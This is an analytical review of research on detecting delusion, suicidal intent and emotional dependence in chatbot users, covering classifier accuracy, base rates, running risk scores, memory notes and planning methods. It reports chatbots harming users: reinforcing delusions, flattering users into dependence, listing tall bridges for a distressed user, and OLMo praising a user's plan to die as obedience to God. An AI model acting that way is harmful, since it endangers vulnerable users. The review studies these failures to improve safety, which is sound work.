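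The delusion figures rest on very few messages. The precision of .67 comes from eight correct flags out of twelve, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about .4 to .85. If it is .67, about 9,000 of the 27,677 user messages that Mehta and colleagues counted as delusional were not. The recall of .80 (eight of ten) is probably too high, because the classifier had already flagged half of the sample, which makes missed cases scarce. Across all 28 codes, recall was .96 in the full sample but .76 among the randomly chosen messages. Precision among the random messages was only .39, probably because many flags came from broad codes, such as the one for attributing "grand significance" to the user's ideas.

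All three human raters agreed on only thirteen of the twenty messages in the delusion test. On the other seven they split two to one, and the majority's answer counted as correct, so some of the classifier's errors may be reasonable readings that one rater shared. More training data would not resolve these cases, because the raters disagreed about what counts as a delusion.

Even a perfectly accurate label would leave out most of what a clinician wants to know. Mehta and colleagues point out that their label records the content of a message and doesn't measure conviction or distress. Conviction, distress and preoccupation distinguish a clinically serious delusion from an odd belief. Martin could write the same sentence about observers and minds on day 6, when he is playing with an idea, and on day 13, when he is losing sleep over it, and both messages would get the same label.

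Two members of Moore's team read every message the classifier had flagged as suicidal or violent, because such messages are so sensitive. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal flags (85 per cent) and 82 of 133 violent ones (62 per cent). This is better evidence of precision than twenty messages would give, but it doesn't measure how many cases the classifier missed. Moore and colleagues mention euphemisms for suicide as one likely source of misses.

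Relying on users to state a diagnosis could miss vulnerable people. Most of the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use were in their first episode, so many of them would have had no such diagnosis to mention.

The test also contained no ordinary users, because Moore and colleagues left out chat histories that showed no evidence of delusions. They warn that their codes describe delusional conversations and can't be used to distinguish them from others. A classifier that did so would have to tell people in Martin's position apart from the far larger number of novelists, mystics, physics students and people being sarcastic.

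### How common the conditions are

The best-known estimates of how many users are at risk come from OpenAI, which used a similar method of written taxonomies, review by outside clinicians and measurement on real conversations. In October 2025, it estimated that in a given week 0.07 per cent of active ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group. The technology newsletter Platformer put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million at the time, which makes the groups about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. OpenAI does not seem to have published newer estimates.

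OpenAI also reports agreement of 71 to 77 per cent among its clinicians. They were judging whether the chatbot's replies were desirable, not whether the users were ill, so the figure doesn't measure how accurate the prevalence estimates are. Some of this agreement would also be expected by chance, since two people who answered by tossing coins would agree half the time. If the clinicians approved of about half the replies, their agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly .42 to .54, about the same as for Moore's raters on delusions.

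OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect when conditions are this rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags one healthy user in a thousand. If it flagged 0.15 per cent of all users, about two-thirds of those flags would be false, and the true rate would be about 0.06 per cent. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected for false flags, and it gives no precision or recall for the classifiers behind the estimates. Missed cases would make the true rate higher, and some people in crisis never mention it to a chatbot.

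### False alarms

OpenAI acknowledges the underlying problem in a footnote, saying it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

How bad this gets depends on the base rate $p$, the recall $r$, and the false-positive rate $f$, which is the share of people without the condition whom the system flags.

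$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

This example uses OpenAI's base rates, but its recall and false-positive rates are assumptions chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic. If 0.15 per cent of 800 million weekly users express suicidal intent, that is 1.2 million people. A system with 90 per cent recall would find 1,080,000 of them and miss 120,000. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it would also wrongly flag about 8 million other users, so only 12 per cent of its flags would be right. With a rate of 0.1 per cent, it would wrongly flag about 800,000, and 57 per cent of its flags would be right.

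| Condition | Assumed base rate | Precision if 1% of other users are flagged | Precision if 0.1% of other users are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 6% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 12% | 57% |
| Heightened attachment | 0.15% | 12% | 57% |

Better recall would barely improve precision. If the system found every suicidal user but still wrongly flagged 1 per cent of other users, its precision would rise only from 12 to 13 per cent. Nearly all of any improvement in precision has to come from fewer false alarms.

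The rates in this example are per user per week, but a classifier usually judges one message at a time, so it has a hundred chances to wrongly flag somebody who sends a hundred messages a week. If the errors were independent and a single flagged message was enough to flag the user, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent per message would flag nearly 10 per cent of such users every week. To keep the weekly rate for these users at 0.1 per cent, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one message in 100,000.

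The delusion label falls far short of that standard. In the nineteen histories, it applied to 15.3 per cent of the users' messages. If a third of those labels were wrong, about 5 per cent of the users' messages were falsely labelled. The rate would be lower in ordinary traffic, where fewer people discuss souls and resonance, but it would need to be thousands of times lower to meet the standard. A monitor for false belief therefore can't sensibly act on a single labelled message.

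Real errors aren't independent, which is better for most users and worse for a few. A person writing a thriller about a man who hears voices might be wrongly flagged every evening for months, while someone who only asks for recipes never is. Eight million false flags a week could therefore fall largely on the same people, so far fewer people might be affected over a year than if the errors were independent.

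Checking twice can reduce false alarms, as Ash does with its fast filter and slower second model. If the first check had the 12 per cent precision of the example, a second with the same recall and false-positive rate would keep 972,000 of the 1,080,000 real cases and only about 80,000 of the 8 million false ones. Precision would rise to 92 per cent, and the two checks together would still find 81 per cent of all real cases. This assumes that the second model makes different mistakes from the first. If both wrongly flag the thriller, the second check adds little, so it should probably use information that the first did not have, such as the rest of the conversation or a human reviewer's judgement.

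A precision of 12 per cent would be tolerable for showing a helpline banner, but not for sending the police to visit a user.

### Lessons from suicide prediction

Psychiatric researchers have tried something similar for years, using health records and surveys to predict who will attempt suicide. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* reviews 53 studies of models that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The models flagged 45 to 82 per cent of the people who went on to harm themselves, and wrongly flagged 5 to 9 per cent of the others. At the rates of suicide and self-harm in the studies, 6 to 17 per cent of flags were correct. According to the review's calculations, 0.1 per cent would be correct in populations where these outcomes are rare.

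A second review, *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, reports a much higher average precision of 41 per cent, though individual studies ranged from 2 to 100 per cent. Its models were probably worse, judging by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a model is to flag someone who has the condition than someone who doesn't. The ratio was between 6.5 and 9.9 in the first review. In the second, the average recall of 68 per cent and average false-positive rate of 19 per cent imply a ratio of about 3.6. For such a model to reach 41 per cent precision, about 16 per cent of the people it checked must have had the condition. These estimates are rough because the averages come from different sets of studies. The second review included suicidal thoughts, which are far more common than suicide. A developer who tests a classifier on a set of conversations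 with unusually many crises will likewise get a higher precision than the classifier would have in ordinary use.

The two imaginary chatbot monitors in the example above have likelihood ratios of 90 and 900, which is generous, because the best ratio in the first review was about 10. With a ratio of 10 and a base rate of 0.15 per cent, precision would be only 1.5 per cent.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the models in the first review had to predict a future event, often from old records, whereas a chatbot monitor reads what a person is writing now. Recognising that somebody has stated a plan is much easier than predicting that an apparently healthy patient will form one. But most people who say they want to die don't go on to kill themselves, so a monitor could detect such statements almost perfectly and still be wrong most of the time about who will act. Its developers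 should be clear about whether they are measuring how well it detects these statements or how well it predicts who will act, especially if the system can alert other people.

### Measuring dependence

Dependence is harder to label than a stated plan or belief. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that are often confused. Emotional reliance means turning to an AI for support, which may be harmless. Overreliance is reliance that grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. This is close to what other sources mean by dependence. Relational harm is the damage that may follow, such as lost friendships. A person can show overreliance without visible harm, or come to harm without overreliance.

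They then looked for these patterns in conversations that 110 adult users of two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI, had donated to an earlier study. They removed 41 transcripts that were purely role-play, because a line written for a character is weak evidence about the user who wrote it. In the remaining 114 conversations, annotators looked for fourteen behaviours linked to overreliance. At least one appeared in 63.2 per cent of conversations, but in only 9.8 per cent of the users' messages. Signs of harm appeared in 10.5 per cent of conversations.

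Those percentages correspond to 72 conversations with a warning behaviour and 12 with harm. Even if all 12 were among the 72, a monitor that flagged all 72 would be correct only one time in six, which is a poor result in a group where harm is fairly common. This figure may understate the danger because some harm never appears in the transcript, but a single behaviour is still weak evidence. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on recurring combinations of behaviours instead.

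Freely available language models detected twelve of the fourteen behaviours satisfactorily in at least one configuration. This is a lenient test, since a deployed monitor can't choose its best configuration after seeing the answers, and some of the behaviours came from only a few users.

The signals researchers use fall roughly into time, exclusivity and distress at loss. Time is the easiest to record because the company already has the data, but it doesn't distinguish a lonely user from a busy programmer. Exclusivity means that the chatbot is crowding out other people, which shows only in remarks like Martin's about football. Distress at loss is probably the most telling. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. But a monitor has nothing to read when the chatbot is unavailable,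 which is when this distress is clearest.

Some evidence of dependence appears outside users' conversations with the chatbot. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) studied 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one of them for people who feel addicted to chatbots. They classed 176 posts as mainly about dependence and displaced relationships, and 153 as mainly about relapse, recovery and support. These users described their loss of control on a forum and may never have mentioned it to the chatbot.

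### A four-week trial and a year-long survey

The largest experiment on dependence measured it with questionnaires. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything the person liked). Participants rated their emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, which covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and feeling a need for it. They also reported their loneliness, time with other people and compulsive use.

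For the same amount of daily use, people who used the engaging voice ended up slightly less dependent than people who typed (a coefficient of −0.11), as did people who used the neutral voice (−0.07). People given personal topics were slightly less dependent than those who talked about whatever they liked (−0.06). Among heavy users, non-personal conversation was associated with greater dependence. These differences are small, but they are evidence against building a monitor that treats emotional talk as the main warning sign.

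The trial's most quoted result is that people who spent longer with the chatbot each day were more dependent, lonelier and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how long to use it, and their averages ranged from one minute a day to nearly 28. Heavy use may have made people dependent, or people who were becoming dependent may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT made anyone more dependent or lonely than they would otherwise have been.

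Most participants were also far from the condition that worries clinicians. They used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average, and their mean dependence score after the first week was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale. People who scored high at that point tended to score high at the end, so an early questionnaire might identify some of those at risk. But because most participants were light users, the trial provides little evidence about the small group a monitor is meant for.

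*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people for much longer. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later, 108 of whom had stopped using the app. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so, and they also used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves than other users. Intensive use at the start was not directly associated with well-being a year later. Continued use was associated with lower well-being, but this indirect link between initial intensity and well-being was tiny. A person one standard deviation above average in initial intensity had well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use.

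Time spent with other people accounted for most of that association. Users who were more engaged with the app at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. This is consistent with chatbots displacing human company, but the second survey measured app use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so unhappy people may instead have gone out less and chatted more. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had also dropped out.

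Both studies asked people how much time they spent with others. A chatbot company could do the same with an occasional short questionnaire, which might well measure dependence better than a classifier that infers it from passing remarks. Some users would refuse to answer or would understate the problem, but they would at least know the company was asking.

### Who sets the threshold

None of these studies establishes how much dependence is too much. Nguyen and colleagues contrast this with overreliance on AI for decisions, where there is a fairly clear test of whether the person accepted a wrong answer. When someone uses a chatbot for comfort, there is no wrong answer of that kind to check for. A widower who talks to a chatbot every night might be avoiding his friends, or he might have none left. Attachment can also have mixed effects. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey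 in which attachment was associated with higher well-being but also with a less clear sense of self.

Nguyen and colleagues look for qualities such as compulsion and exclusivity instead of setting a cutoff based on intensity. This is a sensible way to describe the problem, but somebody still has to decide how many cancelled evenings make a relationship exclusive, and that decision can greatly change how many users count as dependent. OpenAI found signs of heightened attachment in 0.15 per cent of weekly users, while Nguyen and colleagues found at least one warning behaviour in 63.2 per cent of conversations. Much of that gap arises because OpenAI studied a week of use of a general assistant, while Nguyen and colleagues studied whole chat histories from companion apps, but some of it comes from what each group chose to count.

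Companies currently set the thresholds for flagging users of their own products, and those that profit from use have a conflict of interest. A strict threshold would probably flag some of their most active customers. Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on for more than twice as long on average after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. The romantic messages may not have caused the extra length, since people who are already absorbed may be more likely to declare love. Even so, a company that discouraged such messages would risk losing some of its heaviest use.

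The conflict doesn't always favour a lax threshold. A company facing lawsuits over users' deaths might prefer to flag too many people to show that it took precautions. There is also no evidence that OpenAI set its threshold in bad faith, and its trial with MIT reported an unflattering link between heavy use and dependence. But OpenAI defined emotional reliance, measured how common it was, and used the same definition when it reported that an update had cut undesirable replies in such conversations by about 80 per cent. Outsiders can't tell how those figures would change under a stricter definition.

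Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities, including borderline cases where the pattern of use was worrying but nobody reported harm. Those cases would be the most useful for setting a threshold, because a small change in the definition would reclassify them.

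## Keeping track of a user's state over time

A classifier could label each of Martin's messages correctly and still miss most of what happened to him, because his theory, the skipped football game and the gift to his nephew were worrying only when viewed as a sequence.

Earlier messages can also change what a later one means. Morrin reproduces a benchmark test in which a user mentions losing a job and, in the same message, asks for a list of tall bridges, which GPT-5 supplied. A careful check of that message could have connected the job loss to the request. But if the user had mentioned the job loss on Monday and asked about bridges on Thursday, checking each message separately would have missed the connection.

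Most safety tests are too short to reveal gradual change. Morrin notes that the newer multi-turn tests tend to last five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes a longer test in which a simulated patient starts with everyday stress and moves step by step towards topics where a chatbot is likely to overstep its role. No single message is risky enough to provoke a refusal. Even this test stops after 20 turns, so it misses failures that would appear later.

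Weilnhammer and colleagues grouped their 810 simulated conversations by how the chatbot's scores changed and found four patterns. Some conversations stayed safe, some worsened gradually, some turned bad after the first turn and stayed bad, and some worsened and then recovered. These scores describe the chatbot, but a user's state can presumably change in the same ways, so a tracker has to detect gradual worsening without treating all worsening as permanent.

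### Running scores

The simplest way to carry information forward is to blend each new reading with the old score. Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, describe a therapy app with a talking avatar, meant for use under a clinician's supervision, that does this for emotions. After each statement, a language model rates the user's anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from 0 to 1. The app then updates its running estimate of each emotion:

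$$\text{new state} = 0.6 \times \text{current reading} + 0.4 \times \text{previous state}$$

Suppose a monitor applied the same rule to a single risk score, starting at 0.20, and acted whenever the score passed 0.5. The table shows the score after each of three increasingly worrying messages and a joke. For comparison, the last column shows the score under a slower rule, which weights the current reading at 0.1 and the previous score at 0.9.

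| Message | Reading | Score (current reading weighted 0.6) | Score (current reading weighted 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| First | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Fourth (a joke) | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

With the faster rule, the monitor acts after the third message, but a single joke cancels the warning. A reading's weight in the score drops from 0.6 to 0.24 after one more message and to less than 0.04 after three, so someone in real danger who asked for a recipe would soon look safe.

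The joke barely changes the slower score, but that score also responds slowly to real danger. A user whose score starts at 0.20 would have to send seven messages in a row rated 0.8 before it passed 0.5. The slower rule also produces stale labels, which outlast the condition they describe. From a score of 0.8, it takes 19 messages rated 0.1 to bring the score back below 0.20, compared with three under the faster rule.

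A developer could let the score rise quickly and fall slowly, using the 0.6 weight for readings above the current score and the 0.1 weight for readings below it. The joke would then lower the score only from 0.64 to 0.59. But the score would fall just as slowly after a false alarm, and it would take 17 messages like the joke to bring it below 0.20. That slow recovery may be acceptable for catching acute risk, but this would be a poor way to track dependence, where there is little urgency and a wrong label can do harm for weeks.

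How quickly a score should change depends on what it measures. Emotions can change within minutes, so a fast rule is reasonable for Mind Companion's purpose. Beliefs last longer. In the nineteen chat histories that Mehta and colleagues modelled, a user's delusional message kept about three-quarters of its influence on him from one turn to the next, whereas Mind Companion's rule keeps 40 per cent of the previous score. A score for dependence should change very little over an evening.

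Mind Companion also keeps a long-term score for each emotion. At the end of a session, it combines the session's final score, weighted 0.4, with the old long-term score, weighted 0.6. In the example, a long-term score of 0.20 would rise to 0.25 if the session ended after the joke, but to 0.38 if it ended one message earlier. The last two messages make up 84 per cent of the weight in the session score, so the change in the long-term score depends largely on how the session ended.

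In Kamber and colleagues' app, a separate safety monitor judges each statement by itself instead of keeping a running score. If it detects suicidal thoughts or an intent to self-harm, the app ends the conversation, shows crisis resources and locks the user out until a clinician reviews the case. A user's label as at risk doesn't expire, which is workable only because a clinician can remove it. The researchers evaluated the app's replies but not its emotion ratings or its safety monitor, so there is no evidence that 0.6 is the best weight even for emotions.

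There is better evidence that adding up successive readings can be informative. Akpinar and colleagues ran their model-only system on 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations and found that when one reply contained a risky behaviour, the next was more likely than usual to contain it too, so recent flags can help predict the next reply. Different risky behaviours also tended to appear together in the same reply. But false flags cluster too, as they would for the thriller writer, and a running score would make a repeated mistake look like a certainty.

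### Written notes

The safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, so unlike a score, they record the reason for concern. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. They cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI stores them separately from ChatGPT's general memory and for a limited time, which reduces the privacy risk, but it hasn't published how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it.

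The narrow scope excludes Martin's false belief and his isolation, so unless he had mentioned suicide, there might be no note with the context needed to understand the request about the telescope.

OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response before and after the May update, and reported these improvements:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
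| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI gives no starting rates and doesn't specify whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. An improvement of 50 per cent could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent of test cases, or from 40 to 90. Either way, the older version must have done badly on the harm-to-others cases that ran across several conversations. A success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so a gain of 52 per cent means that it gave the intended response in at most 66 per cent of those cases if the gain is relative, or 48 per cent if it is in percentage points.

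We can't attribute all of the gains to the notes, because OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to make better use of earlier context. The notes are mainly meant to link separate conversations, so they may have contributed little to the improvement within a single conversation.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average doesn't show how serious the errors were. If the lowest possible score was 1, about two-thirds of the notes might have had a trivial flaw and scored 4, or about one in six might have been badly wrong and scored 1. The difference matters because an error in a note can affect every later conversation in which ChatGPT uses it.

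These were internal tests on difficult conversations that OpenAI designed to resemble high-risk situations. They can't measure how often the system writes a note about a novelist, how many users have notes, or whether the notes made anyone safer. OpenAI also tested ordinary chats, where users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. That result is reassuring about routine requests, such as those for recipes, but less informative about an ambiguous request from someone whose crisis ended a month ago, where an outdated note could do the most harm.

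*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra et al., 2026) studied what an assistant with memory does once a crisis has passed. The researchers built simulated users from the donated chat histories of 22 people and ran 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each. The assistant, Google's Gemma 4 31B, kept dated notes about the user. In two-thirds of the simulations, they inserted a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety.

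A language model then tracked the user's recovery through four states: acute, settling, open to next steps, and rebuilding. The user moved up one state after two separate messages that showed improvement, but any new crisis returned them directly to acute. Like the score that rises quickly and falls slowly, this scale responds faster to bad news than to good news. Min and colleagues counted advice as lagging if it offered immediate calming techniques to a user who was already open to longer-term help.

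When users didn't bring up the crisis again, the assistant's advice lagged in 41.6 per cent of the cases where it could have after an anxiety crisis, 25.9 per cent after suicidal thoughts and 19.0 per cent after self-harm. Stale memories of the crisis explain only part of this, because the assistant also gave lagging advice in calm stretches of the same conversations. The overall rate was 19.2 per cent in crisis conversations and 14.4 per cent in matched calm stretches. Only anxiety crises showed a reliable difference on their own (25.9 against 12.2 per cent).

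The assistant also moved too fast when users didn't return to the crisis. About a fifth of its advice in those cases was premature, such as urging someone who was still struggling to make long-term commitments. So changing how long notes are kept probably wouldn't be enough, since keeping them for less time would risk more premature advice and keeping them longer would risk more lag.

Some simulated users claimed to be fine while still showing signs of distress. Only 3.4 per cent of the advice they received was premature, so a cheerful claim misled this assistant much less than the joke distorted the running score. But a system that is slow to move on may also score well here, because caution is correct when the user is hiding distress. The same caution would count as lag if the user had recovered. Language models played the users and judged the advice, and Min and colleagues didn't measure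 anyone's well-being.

Stale labels matter more as their consequences grow. In October 2026, OpenAI announced new safeguards against violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), if a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more conservative with information that could be misused. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) adds that the company may temporarily pause an account if the user seems fixated on violence across several chats. A crime writer with a few mistaken flags could temporarily lose access to their account.

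### Planning ahead

Scores and notes summarise what has already happened. Shielded Trajectory Sampling, which Picano and Niyato published in September 2026, also calculates how the conversation may develop. It starts from the system's probability for each of the five stages of dependence and chooses among five types of reply: reinforcing companionship, agreeing, sticking to the task, challenging the user's claims, and redirecting the user to other people. Each type has a usefulness score, from 1.00 for companionship to 0.25 for redirection.

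A plan assigns one type of reply to each of the next few turns. The system assumes that it will redirect the user after the plan ends, and works out the chance that the user will reach the final stage, in which the chatbot has replaced human relationships, within eight turns. It repeats the calculation with three different models of how the user might react, and keeps the plan only if the chance of harm is acceptable under all of them. With a limit of 5 per cent, the condition is:

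$$\min_{\theta}\ \Pr\nolimits_{\theta}(\text{no harm within 8 turns} \mid \text{plan}) \ge 0.95$$

Here $\theta$ stands for one of the three models of the user, and the minimum picks out the most pessimistic.

A type of reply remains available if at least one acceptable plan begins with it. To choose among these types, the system weights every acceptable plan by its usefulness and its chance of avoiding harm, then adds up the weights of the plans that begin with each type. It sends a reply of the type with the largest total and plans again after the user's next message. With seven turns there are 5⁷, or 78,125, possible plans, so a neural network estimates the totals. Its choices matched those from the exact calculation in 91 to 100 per cent of decisions, depending on the settings.

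Suppose Martin writes that the chatbot is the only one who understands him. A warm reply carries little immediate risk of replacing his friends, so a filter that considered only the next turn might let it through. But the reply could move him to a stage that he would find hard to leave, and then many of the plans that begin with it would fail the test.

Picano and Niyato tested the planner in 600 simulated conversations of 30 turns per setting. A chatbot that always gave the most "useful" reply led 99.8 per cent of users to the final stage, and one that imitated the sycophancy of existing chatbots led 67.7 per cent there. The table shows the share of conversations that reached the final stage, with the limit at 5 per cent, under the planner and under a filter that uses the conversation's history but looks only one turn ahead. It compares them at settings where the two gave about equally useful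 replies.

| Turns in the planner's plans | Planner, effective redirection | Filter, effective redirection | Planner, weaker redirection | Filter, weaker redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 17.8% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

If redirection works well, the system can wait until the user is in trouble, so planning adds little. In that case, even a filter that read only the current message matched the two-turn planner's 2.7 per cent, though it redirected users in 28 per cent of turns compared with the planner's 18 per cent. Planning helps a great deal when redirection works poorly, because the system then has to stop the user from reaching the later stages at all.

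The planner achieved this with a poor estimate of the user's state. The stage it rated most probable was wrong in 44.1 per cent of turns, and would have been wrong in 65.5 per cent if it had used only the current message. Using earlier messages clearly helps, but a system with this error rate shouldn't be used to report a user's stage. The planner may have worked despite these errors because it had a good model of the simulated world. It was given each user's susceptibility in advance, and the parameters of its three models were all within 25 per cent of that user's profile.

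Real users may not follow those rules. No public dataset labels messages by stage of dependence, so a language model wrote the messages that Picano and Niyato used to link verbal cues to stages. They found no published figure for how often a neutral reply leads to the next stage, so they chose 6 per cent and adjusted it for each user's susceptibility. They based the recovery rate on Mehta and colleagues' work, which concerned delusions, not dependence. Picano and Niyato checked cue detection on 177 real messages, but isolated messages can't show how a relationship develops. They accept that the method still needs validation on real interactions over time. The most important number to measure would be how well redirection works, since the case for planning depends on it.

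### New, shared and memory-free accounts

All these methods assume that the system has the right person's history. If Martin opened a new account, his running score would return to its starting value, ChatGPT would have no notes about him, and a planner would have to guess how susceptible he was. A user who finds the chatbot too cautious has a good reason to open a new account. Switching to another company's chatbot would have the same effect.

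A shared account mixes two people's states. If Martin's score was 0.64 and his sister then asked for a recipe, the faster rule would cut it to 0.32, just as the joke did. A note about Martin's crisis could also make the chatbot oddly careful with her, and she might guess why. In chats without memory, a safety system must either lose the history or keep it against the user's apparent wish. OpenAI describes its notes as separate from ordinary memory, but doesn't specify in its announcement whether they still apply when a user turns memory off.

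Evidence about such accounts is scarce. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and that no parental alerts arrived. A system shouldn't need any history to recognise an explicit statement, so the lack of history doesn't excuse the missing alerts. Repeating the test on long-established accounts would show whether history makes a difference.

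A good single-message check is therefore still necessary for users whom the system doesn't know, though it can do almost nothing about dependence.

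## Whether knowing the user's state makes replies safer

An estimate of the user's state helps only if it leads the chatbot to write a better reply. The chatbot might ignore the estimate, or it might have replied well without one. In 2026, two research teams used simulated users to test whether such estimates improve replies.

### Distress with and without a delusion

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) based 30 fictional users on 40 reported cases in which a chatbot had reinforced someone's delusions. Each user believed that the chatbot was sentient, that they had a real relationship with it, or that they were on a divine mission. A language model played each user for 16 turns. The user started with small talk and grew more distressed, then spent the last four turns hinting at or describing suicide, self-harm or harm to others.

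Each user had two versions of the conversation, one with the delusion and one with only the distress. For example, a barista who stops eating proper meals after a break-up explains in one version that the chatbot fills her up so completely that she doesn't need food, and in the other mentions her eating as a problem. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the delusion from that of the distress.

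The full experiment produced 4,200 conversations with six chatbots. A language model scored each reply, and its safety scores agreed well with human raters' scores. One measure was whether a reply contained a safety intervention, which is a clear attempt to direct the user to professional, medical, psychological or social support. The table shows how many replies in the last four turns contained one. The bottom four chatbots in the table are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

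| Chatbot | Distress only | Distress with a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 49% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 42% | 12% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 6% |

These figures are averages over three schedules, in which the user's distress grew at different speeds. On the schedule with four turns at each stage, OLMo-3-7B intervened in 37.2 per cent of the last four turns when the user had no delusion and 8.3 per cent when the user had one. In one pair of conversations, the user is a school principal. In the version without a delusion, the principal says the world would probably be better off without them, and OLMo urges them to talk to someone they trust. In the delusional version, the principal describes a concrete plan to die and calls it obedience to God, and OLMo praises the faith behind the decision.

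Aquilina and colleagues found that words associated with suicide were at least as common in the delusional versions, so the danger was no harder to see there. The chatbots could also recognise the distress. When asked to rate it before replying, they gave the highest rating, "moderate", in 94 to 100 per cent of the last four turns in versions without a delusion and 88 to 99 per cent in versions with one. Aquilina and colleagues call this a gap between recognition and intervention.

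The rating scale makes the gap look slightly clearer than it is. "Moderate" covered everything from distress that disturbs a person's sleep to a plan for suicide, so a chatbot could give the correct rating without recognising that the user was in danger. The ratings show that the chatbots could tell the user was unwell, but not that they could recognise acute risk.

Aquilina and colleagues suspect that the chatbots' own earlier replies made them less likely to intervene later. In a sample of the conversations, they counted how many turns in a row each chatbot had accepted the user's premises. Longer runs went with fewer interventions in delusional conversations (a correlation of −0.44) but slightly more in distress-only conversations (+0.26). Longer runs of emotional validation went with fewer interventions in both. This fits the evidence from real chat histories that chatbots' earlier replies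 influence their later ones. But the correlations pool all six chatbots, and a chatbot that accepts every premise may also rarely intervene, whatever happened earlier in the conversation.

### What the assessment has to contain

To try to close the gap, Aquilina and colleagues varied what the four open-weight chatbots received before replying. In most of the eight conditions, the model first read the conversation and wrote an assessment, advice on how to reply, or both. The software then added this text to the model's instructions for the reply. The table shows how strongly the replies confirmed the delusion (from 0, the safest score, to 2) and how often they contained an intervention in the last four turns.

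| What the chatbot received | Confirmed the delusion | Intervened, with delusion | Intervened, distress only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions only | 0.88 | 36% | 47% |
| Summary of the conversation | 0.94 | 28% | 41% |
| Advice only | 0.88 | 34% | 46% |
| Distress assessment | 0.83 | 38% | 58% |
| Distress assessment and advice | 0.75 | 43% | 58% |
| General safety instructions | 0.75 | 40% | 53% |
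| Delusion assessment | 0.66 | 39% | 47% |
| Delusion assessment and advice | 0.60 | 45% | 58% |

Assessing distress raised the intervention rate by 11 percentage points when the user was only distressed, but by 2 points when the user was also deluded. For users who were also deluded, its effect on harmful replies disappeared too. Aquilina and colleagues report that effect as an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20 per cent chance means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference and a ratio below 1 means the outcome became less likely.

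In distress-only conversations, assessing distress multiplied the odds of a more harmful reply by 0.36. In delusional conversations, it had almost no effect, multiplying the odds by 0.97. This second figure is 0.36 times the interaction ratio of 2.69.

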